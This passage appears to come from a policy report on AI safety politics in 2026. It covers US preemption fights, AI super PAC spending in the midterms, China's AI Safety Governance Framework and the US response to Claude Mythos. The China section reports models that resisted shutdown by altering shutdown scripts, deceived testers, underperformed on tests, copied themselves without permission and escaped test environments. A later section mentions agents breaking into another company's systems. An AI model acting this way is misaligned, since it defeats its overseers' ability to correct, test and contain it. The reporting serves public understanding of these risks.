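That vote overstates the Senate's support for AI safety laws. After the compromise collapsed, even the ban's supporters had no reason to stay on the losing side, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The objections that defeated the ban were mostly about children, artists and states' rights. The winning coalition included people worried about catastrophic risk, but it would probably have won without them.

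Donald Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025. In an executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to strike it down. EPIC, a privacy group, makes the same point and has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

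In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the suspension covers laws on the *development* of AI, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious targets. In return, the 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

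The federal draft was therefore stricter on audits than California's law, because the state's legislators had removed the audit requirement. But one safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Few of the law's defenders wanted to give it up for three years in exchange for federal audits, perhaps because the state would get nothing back if Congress later weakened them. Congress had not passed an override by the November elections.

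### The money on each side

Opponents of state laws also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

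It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation, and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. If this works, the super PAC never has to spend most of the money, because politicians are afraid of becoming the next target.

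The main group formed against it, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations for elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the super PACs. Two smaller groups focused on defeating industry-friendly candidates. Guardrails Alliance drew support from technology workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together's leaders included a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

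According to a tracker cited by Gage, groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million on elections, about 1.6 times the $27.9 million spent by the industry's groups. The writer Molly White, who runs a second tracker, grouped the committees differently and counted $79 million in all. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found that $50.2 million of this helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans.

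These totals probably miss some of the industry's spending. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign, so around $50 million of its announced backing is in neither its bank account nor the industry's total. Some of that money may never have arrived, and some may have been spent on things the trackers do not count. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

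### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, as its first big target when he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

A candidate who had written an AI safety law lost, even though his allies spent far more to help him than his opponents spent against him. But the industry did not gain an ally in Congress. The winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take instructions from either of them on children, jobs or the environment (Fortune, 2026).

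The attack may also have backfired. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. Afterwards Leading the Future became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million available. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

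### The results of November 2026

Leading the Future lost all three close races in which it backed Republicans. It spent the most backing Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. The figures below come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | Industry side | Safety side | Winner |
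|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican) | – | Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Flint (Republican) | – | Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Davis (Democrat) |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
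| Colorado, 8th district | – | $600,000 against Evans (Republican) | Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Marques (Republican), in the primary | Figures (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts |

Party explains these results better than a voter backlash against the AI industry does. The Republican lost in six of the seven contests, regardless of which side supported them. In Florida, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, the industry's Democrat beat the safety side's Republican with less than a third as much money from the networks. In four more races that Gage lists, two Democrats won and two Republicans lost with Public First's support. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for* that Democrats took both houses of Congress that night. A wave of that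 size would have elected most of the winners without any AI money.

The same problem affects the record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, the best of the election. Gage credits the two groups with defeating all 11 of their targets, but warns that their effect is hard to separate from the wave's. Jon Husted, an Ohio senator, is counted twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans.

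Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election had records favourable to the industry. Newsweek did not give the share of Republicans who kept their seats with similar records. If most of them did, supporting AI made no difference.

Wiener's race offers a cleaner comparison, because he and his opponent, Connie Chan, were both Democrats. He won Pelosi's former seat even though Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Public First's non-profit arm reportedly put another $3 million behind him in October (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). But *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) gives several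 ordinary reasons for his victory, including at least $18 million in spending on his behalf and $5 million on hers. Writing two AI safety bills evidently did not ruin his career, but it is less clear that it won him votes.

### Did AI matter to voters after all?

Voters opposed data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, approving 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas, so a Democratic wave cannot explain these results (remarks reported in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

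Polls of the same voters differ widely on how much AI mattered to them. Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal works for Republicans, found that AI came last among the issues that had driven people's votes, at 1%. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based its headline on a similar result. The gap probably has the same cause as in the pre-election polls, where AI scored much higher if voters could name several issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres.

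### Can a popular cause beat a well-funded opponent?

The record from California to Washington suggests that public support for AI safety can prevail over industry money, but mainly when it is defending existing laws. The industry needed Congress to pass a new law to override the states' laws, and there are many ways to stop a bill in Congress. State legislators who wanted SB 1047 also needed a new law, and the governor alone could stop it. The side that wanted change lost in both cases, and the public was probably on the safety side each time.

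Allies mattered too. Republican governors and people worried about children helped defeat the ban on state laws, and they had influence with senators whom AI researchers could not easily reach. Anthropic supported SB 53, so Newsom could sign it without appearing to oppose the whole industry. Anthropic's support for SB 1047 had been much weaker.

Heavy election spending, by contrast, seems to work badly once people notice it. On an obscure subject, a politician may give in to a rich opponent because nobody else is paying attention. Leading the Future made the subject less obscure, and its money gave opponents something to campaign against. The 2026 results make the threat of industry money less frightening to a legislator considering the next bill, though they are poor evidence that voters will reward AI safety.

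However, the industry may not need to win elections. Liability, outside audits and the power to block a release were the parts of SB 1047 that would have cost companies the most. Ordinary lobbying and a veto had removed all three from California's law before Leading the Future spent anything on a congressional race.

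## China's AI Safety Governance Framework: how expert advice enters official policy

Most of China's argument over frontier AI takes place out of public view, among scholars, companies and officials, whereas California's took place in hearings, polls and a public veto message. Outsiders have to reconstruct the Chinese argument from official texts. One of the most useful is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published every September since 2024. Comparing the three versions shows roughly when scientists' warnings reached an official document and how the wording changed.

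### Sheehan's policy funnel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, describes China's AI policymaking as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a real-world problem, such as a wave of AI-made fraud. The party's ideology and its leaders' priorities then determine whether the problem deserves attention and which answers are acceptable. Within those limits, scholars, think tanks and companies debate what to do. Finally, the bureaucracy chooses among their ideas and writes the rules.

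Kingdon's framework also requires a recognised problem and a ready proposal, but the funnel gives ideology a much larger role. Chinese scholars can publicly disagree about how companies should label AI-made videos, but they cannot usefully propose that the party stop deciding what people may watch.

Concern about loss of control gets through the ideological layer fairly easily because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's. A proposal that would slow down Chinese AI has a harder time, because the leadership wants AI throughout the economy and, in Sheehan and Singer's judgement, still gives development more weight than risk.

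### Who carries the warnings

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, in a speech at China's main AI event, the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that once AI runs its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Zheng had not spoken publicly about such dangers before. It is not known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning.

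Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both at Tsinghua University, connect Chinese officials with foreign scientists. In July 2025 they signed the "Shanghai Consensus", the statement from the fourth International Dialogue on AI Safety. Earlier statements had mostly described future risks, but this one claimed that some existing systems could already undermine their makers' controls and tended to do so. Around the same time, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and technology. The official accounts of both meetings mention safety only in general terms.

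Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does both research and policy work. He is known for the "45-degree law", the idea that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, forming a diagonal line when one is charted against the other. An official from China's main economic planning agency praised the idea at the 2025 conference. In one of the laboratory's experiments, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, researchers put 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload. More than half showed a tendency to copy themselves without permission.

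Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to bodies like Britain's AI safety institute. Unlike the British institute, which is a government agency, CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, though a Chinese official has confirmed that it had government support. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, called its creation a pivotal moment but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. It may already be losing its role abroad. In 2025 the newsletter Geopolitechs predicted that a planned international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organization was established in Shanghai in July 2026.

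The warnings have also reached institutions that deal with national security. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading security think tank, named two global dangers, loss of control over self-learning AI and the possibility that great powers might misjudge each other. She did so in an interview otherwise very critical of the United States, so concern about loss of control in China is not limited to people who work closely with Western scientists.

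Much of what foreigners know about these people comes from Concordia AI, which works with several of them and wants China to take frontier risks seriously. It therefore has a reason to notice encouraging signs. Its newsletters are more credible because they also report many discouraging ones.

### Who drafts the Framework

TC260 led the work on the first version and collected suggestions from across the AI field. CNCERT-CC, China's emergency response team for computer networks, organised the drafting of the second version, with help from universities, laboratories and companies. TC260 led again in 2026. The CAC, as the regulator, guided the work.

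Because experts help write the framework, they are much closer to the official text than California's working group was. Their influence is also harder to trace, because the regulator and the companies it regulates take part in the same process and no sentence has a named author. Individual experts appear by name mainly when they explain the finished text. After the second version, the CAC's website carried a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called the framework's new emphasis on keeping AI under human control a "major leap", according to China Daily.

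### From a remote possibility to reported behaviour

Loss of control has become more prominent in each version, and the drafters have come to describe it as something closer at hand.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of loss of control | Last item among the ethical risks | A governing principle, and first in an appendix on trustworthy AI | The preface, a governing principle and the list of model failures |
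| How near the danger is | "In the future" | Serious enough to need human control at critical stages | Some models have reportedly resisted shutdown |
| Main remedy | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response and a risk framework for agents |
| Open-weight models | A way to depend less on foreign suppliers | Useful to criminals who want to train malicious models | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |

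TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns in a single sentence that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Self-copying and power-seeking were also among the red lines that Yao, Xue and their Western colleagues had agreed on in Beijing six months earlier. The overlap suggests that the drafters had read the same literature, and perhaps the Beijing statement itself.

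Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* said this version gave "substantial treatment" to frontier risks. That is accurate for weapons and cyberattacks but overstates how well the document covers loss of control. A table at the end pairs each risk with a remedy, and the remedy for an AI that seizes control is efficient emergency measures for systems in government, infrastructure and public safety. Such measures, for example an off switch in a power station, would do little to stop a model that had already copied itself elsewhere.

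The second version made preventing loss of control one of the Framework's principles. It called for human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decisions, and for circuit breakers in "extreme situations". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered this attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes. In his view, it brought existential risk into Chinese policy.

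TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete. It warns that models may obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

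TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports, so they are not independent Chinese findings. Including them still matters because a model that disables its shutdown script is harder for officials to dismiss as science fiction than a self-aware AI, and they can ask companies to test for that behaviour.

### Weapons and open-weight models

Sheehan and Singer list weapons misuse among the main areas where the second version broadened the Framework's coverage. However, TC260 had already warned in 2024 that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It had also told developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training.

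The second version added an account of how knowledge of these weapons could spread. It described the risk of losing control over this knowledge, which extremists might obtain through systems that look up documents while composing an answer. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The main remedy was again to tell developers to leave the sensitive data out. If training does inevitably take in such knowledge, that remedy looks inadequate, because a model can combine harmless chemistry from many textbooks into something dangerous.

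Two months later, the State Council published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, this was apparently the first document directly from the central government to highlight them. The white paper did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear, biological or cyber dangers. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international chemical weapons watchdog, which may explain the focus on chemicals.

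Open-weight models were a more delicate subject, because the government generally supports them and Chinese companies lead in publishing them. In 2024 TC260 recommended open-source technology to diversify supply, but warned that flaws in one model could pass to others built on it. In 2025 the drafters applied that warning to open models and added that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but found the proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying.

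The 2026 drafters explain the problem more precisely, noting that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot update every copy. Z.ai had admitted this about GLM-5.3 the month before. The drafters also criticise closed models because their makers alone set the safety rules, in ways that outsiders can hardly check. The comparison does not require a company to keep a dangerous model closed.

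### Self-improving AI and agents

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 says in its preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. It calls for vigilance about whether the pace and direction of this progress could exceed what people can foresee and control.

Zheng had said almost the same thing in Shanghai 14 months earlier, and he too had paired human foresight with human control. This is some of the better evidence that a particular expert's warning reached the text, but it is not proof. By September 2026 many people in both countries were worried about self-improving AI, and the drafters could have taken the idea from any of them.

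The new version's longest appendix is a risk management framework for AI agents. The main text divides their risks into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions:** an agent may have more access than it needs, or an attacker may impersonate it.
- **Planning:** it may misunderstand what the user wants, or an attacker may redirect it.
- **Tools:** the software it calls on may return corrupted data.
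- **Memory:** false information that it stores today may distort its decisions later.

Most of this is ordinary computer security. The AI Safety Governance Framework goes further in its section on cyberattacks, which warns that an agent with a legitimate goal might decide by itself to attack another system to achieve that goal, leaving no human attacker to catch.

TC260 had prepared for this appendix by setting up a working group on AI safety and publishing a 90-page study of agents, which identified 11 threats. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the study mostly concerned near-term problems such as data leaks. But the study's proposals for limiting agents' autonomy and letting people intervene suggested some worry about loss of control. Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, told Sixth Tone that experts at the July conference also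 feared that threats were developing faster than society's defences.

### Xi Jinping on losing control of AI

Senior leaders began to mention the danger more often during the same period. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2025, one of the party's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Premier Li Qiang went further in June 2026, saying that humanity could lose control if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage.

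Xi raised loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. On 17 July he attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" that must always remain under human control, and asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" to be constantly improved. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies described this as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The speech is also unusually good evidence of his views, or at least of what he wants others to think they are, because outsiders normally see only summaries of what he tells the Politburo about AI.

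Safety was one of four themes in the speech, and it came after innovation and economic growth. The new commitments were 5,000 training places for developing countries, international cooperation centres, and help for 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system, none of which concerned the control of advanced AI.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept the demand for human control but left out the sentence on loss of control. This omission deserves little weight because the summary also left out other memorable lines, such as Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

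What Xi meant by control is less clear. Arcesati notes that "controllable" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay that seemed to interpret human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power. On that reading, a loss of control would include a student who can no longer write without a chatbot, as well as a model that resists shutdown. Arcesati therefore doubts that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' concerns, though she thinks Xi's reference to "inherent" risks may show some worry about flaws in the models themselves.

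### Did Xi borrow from the experts, or they from him?

The dates suggest that the term "loss of control" passed from experts to China's top leaders. TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, four months before Xi raised it at the Politburo session and ten months before he publicly applied it to AI. Similarly, TC260 proposed an emergency response system for AI incidents in 2024, and Xi called for one the following April.

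The vocabulary matches too. In July 2026, Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", using the Chinese names of two of the Framework's three risk categories. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that the category translated as either "secondary" or "derivative" was added only in the second version. The words are common enough in Chinese that a speechwriter could have chosen them independently, but the pairing is distinctive.

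Two months after the speech, the 2026 drafters borrowed from Xi in turn. They copied his sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response word for word into their principle on preventing loss of control, and they took the opening of their preface from the same speech. Together, the three versions suggest that the experts and their regulator supplied the idea, and that Xi's endorsement then made it safer and more useful to repeat. Someone who read only the third version would probably conclude that Xi had thought of the principle and the experts had obeyed.

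China's technical progress and diplomatic ambition may also explain why the leadership was willing to listen. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese officials had treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Once the models approached the frontier, the danger became more relevant, and China's claim to global leadership required it to address other countries' worries. On this account, the subject would have come to Xi's attention even without the experts, but they would still have influenced how he talked about it because their categories and proposals were ready when he needed them.

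Chinese public opinion is a less likely cause. When TC260 recommended in 2024 that officials teach the public more about AI's risks and set up a way for people to complain, it was planning for public concern rather than responding to a demand.

### Reasons to doubt the experts' influence

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that academic debates about AI governance have had limited influence on policy. It says the government became more cautious after an early wave of rules, and that the CAC used the yearly Framework to stay influential without issuing new binding laws. The Framework therefore looks partly like a substitute for regulation. This account is consistent with the evidence about vocabulary, since experts can influence what officials write without changing what companies must do.

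A November 2025 report supports the sceptical view. The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published proposals from about 40 experts led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The experts warned of dangers to human survival and called for international procedures for suspending risky experiments, but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. *AI Safety in China* concluded that experts, not political leaders, were still driving the discussion there. Xi gave his speech eight months later, so that judgement may have soon become outdated.

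Government bodies also disagree about priorities. CAICT gave loss of control its medium-to-low ranking only ten weeks after TC260 made preventing it a principle. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher despite doing much less damage, because they were already happening. This is a sensible way to allocate inspectors, but it works badly for a danger that might be irreversible, since it would stay near the bottom of the list until shortly before it arrived. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring. Its report did not discuss weapons of mass destruction, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned publicly about them that July.

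As late as May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, discussion in China was mainly about American chip restrictions, model filing, content rules and copyright. Some Chinese experts also asked why the United States, which has no basic federal AI law, expected to lead the conversation on safety.

The Framework shows how much *anquan* can cover. In 2024 TC260's list of risks included AI-generated content that threatens "ideological security" and social media bots that might gain the power to set the agenda online. Every version that can be compared directly also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. The 2026 version includes this complaint in the same chapter as models that refuse to shut down. Counting the risks in the document would therefore exaggerate China's attention to AI safety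 in the English sense.

Version 3.0 also keeps development as the first aim, describing innovation as the "primary task" and the prevention of risk as the starting point and goal. It says regulators should tolerate mistakes in new technology and use "sandboxes", controlled settings where companies can try products under supervision. But it also promises timely action against risks to human survival and calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk. It does not explain which aim should prevail if they conflict, and a standards committee would probably not be the body to decide that.

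### What is binding, and what officials enforce

In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI describes Chinese policy as a series of layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The binding regulations deal least with loss of control over AI.

| Measure | Legal force | Treatment of frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Binding law | General promise of better risk monitoring |
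| First national standards on AI security, 2025 | National standards | Mainly current harms |
| Emergency-response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Brief mention of cyberattacks, none of loss of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | Detailed |
| National AI law | Not passed | Some experts propose a power to halt development |

China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since the law took effect in 2017. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring. These commitments are the government's, so the article creates no new duties for developers.

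The emergency guidelines are more practical. TC260 divided incidents into four levels of severity and described how companies should prepare for them, contain them and report the significant ones to regulators. The most serious level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. A company that followed the guidelines would have a response team and a way to suspend its service quickly. Both would also help if a model began to act against its users' instructions, although TC260 did not ask companies to plan for that.

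Standards are the most likely route from the Framework to obligations. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. The second version introduced five levels of risk, based on how a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard. This is fast compared with other countries, but labelling is an easy case because it is technically simple and also helps officials control information. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the first national standards on AI security still focused on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

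Enforcement follows a similar pattern, since the tests that the CAC requires before a model's launch are mostly about content. The regulator can also write strict rules about a specific harm, as it did in banning AI partners for minors. There is little to enforce on loss of control, because the Framework is not binding. A company could ignore its passage on models that resist shutdown without breaking any rule.

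Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting of two model AI laws, wrote in *Science* with colleagues from companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek that Chinese regulation concentrates on AI services. It exempts scientific research and the open release of models. These exemptions have helped Chinese AI grow, but they leave another gap in the rules, because a model could become dangerous during training, before any service exists. The group also recommended more caution with frontier models and asked developers to give better evidence of their safety measures.

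A national AI law could close the gap. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and in October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) was still reporting on experts' drafts. Zhou, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considers the current rules fragmented and poorly implemented. He wants the State Council to have a legal "safety valve", a power to suspend the development or use of a particular technology in extreme cases, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. California's law includes no power this strong. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars have not agreed on whether China needs a comprehensive AI law.

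Xi's call in July for new laws and regulations strengthens the argument of Zhou's side. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the speech to lead first to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. The Framework will have begun to affect companies directly if those tests check whether a model obeys an order to shut down. If they cover only cyberattacks and political content, the warnings about loss of control will have changed official language much more than practice.

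## Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in: incidents and US federal policy in 2026

Official language about losing control of AI changed over two years in China. US officials changed how they talked about AI safety within weeks, after Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its new model could find and exploit flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power grids rely on. By the end of June, the government had made Anthropic withdraw two models and had asked OpenAI to limit a launch. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems on their own. The break-in was much closer to the loss of control scientists had warned about, but it had less visible effect on federal policy.

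### Washington's position in 2025

In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered AI companies to test powerful models for safety and share the results with the government before release. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later he signed a new one that effectively ended the testing requirement, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In Paris that February, Vice President J. D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

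The AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July, was mainly about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government kept CAISI as a small testing body, though companies could decline to work with it.

Officials tended to treat warnings of catastrophe as exaggeration or a business tactic. More than two years after the extinction statement, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get rules that suited it (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025).

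### What Anthropic reported about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

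Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They could then fix flaws before attackers had a tool as good.

Outsiders could check part of Anthropic's report, which matters because a company benefits when people believe its product is uniquely powerful. The software's maintainers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, after Anthropic reported them. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Claude Mythos, so the evidence of danger did not come only from Anthropic.

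On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve chair, met the heads of large banks to make sure they were protecting their systems (Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026)). Many of the bankers were already in Washington, so the meeting may have been less dramatic than it sounded. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that month.

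These officials were listening to a company that their own government was fighting in court. The Defense Department had tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Officials therefore had reason to dismiss a warning from Anthropic, and the fact that they did not suggests they found the evidence convincing.

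### How officials' language changed

In April, 14 months after dismissing hand-wringing about AI safety in Paris, Vance held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) report in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* that a White House briefing had alarmed him and that he feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants.

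The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, then said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA is the US agency that approves medicines). Wiles and Sacks quickly played down his remark, according to Axios's *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

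Officials now talked mostly about criminals and foreign states using AI to hack American targets, and much less about AI systems that people could not control. Sacks, who had left his post in March, objected even to this narrower concern, complaining that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" when companies could use the same tools to strengthen their defences.

### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

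Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May. He called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, while some of the invited executives were flying to Washington. The draft order would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, call the draft about as modest a response as a government could have made.

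Sacks had called Trump that morning. He feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and slow down American companies. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models, made similar calls, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the draft. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that.

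Twelve days later he signed a very similar order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes. The signed order shortened early access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and gave the Commerce Secretary a role in the consultations.

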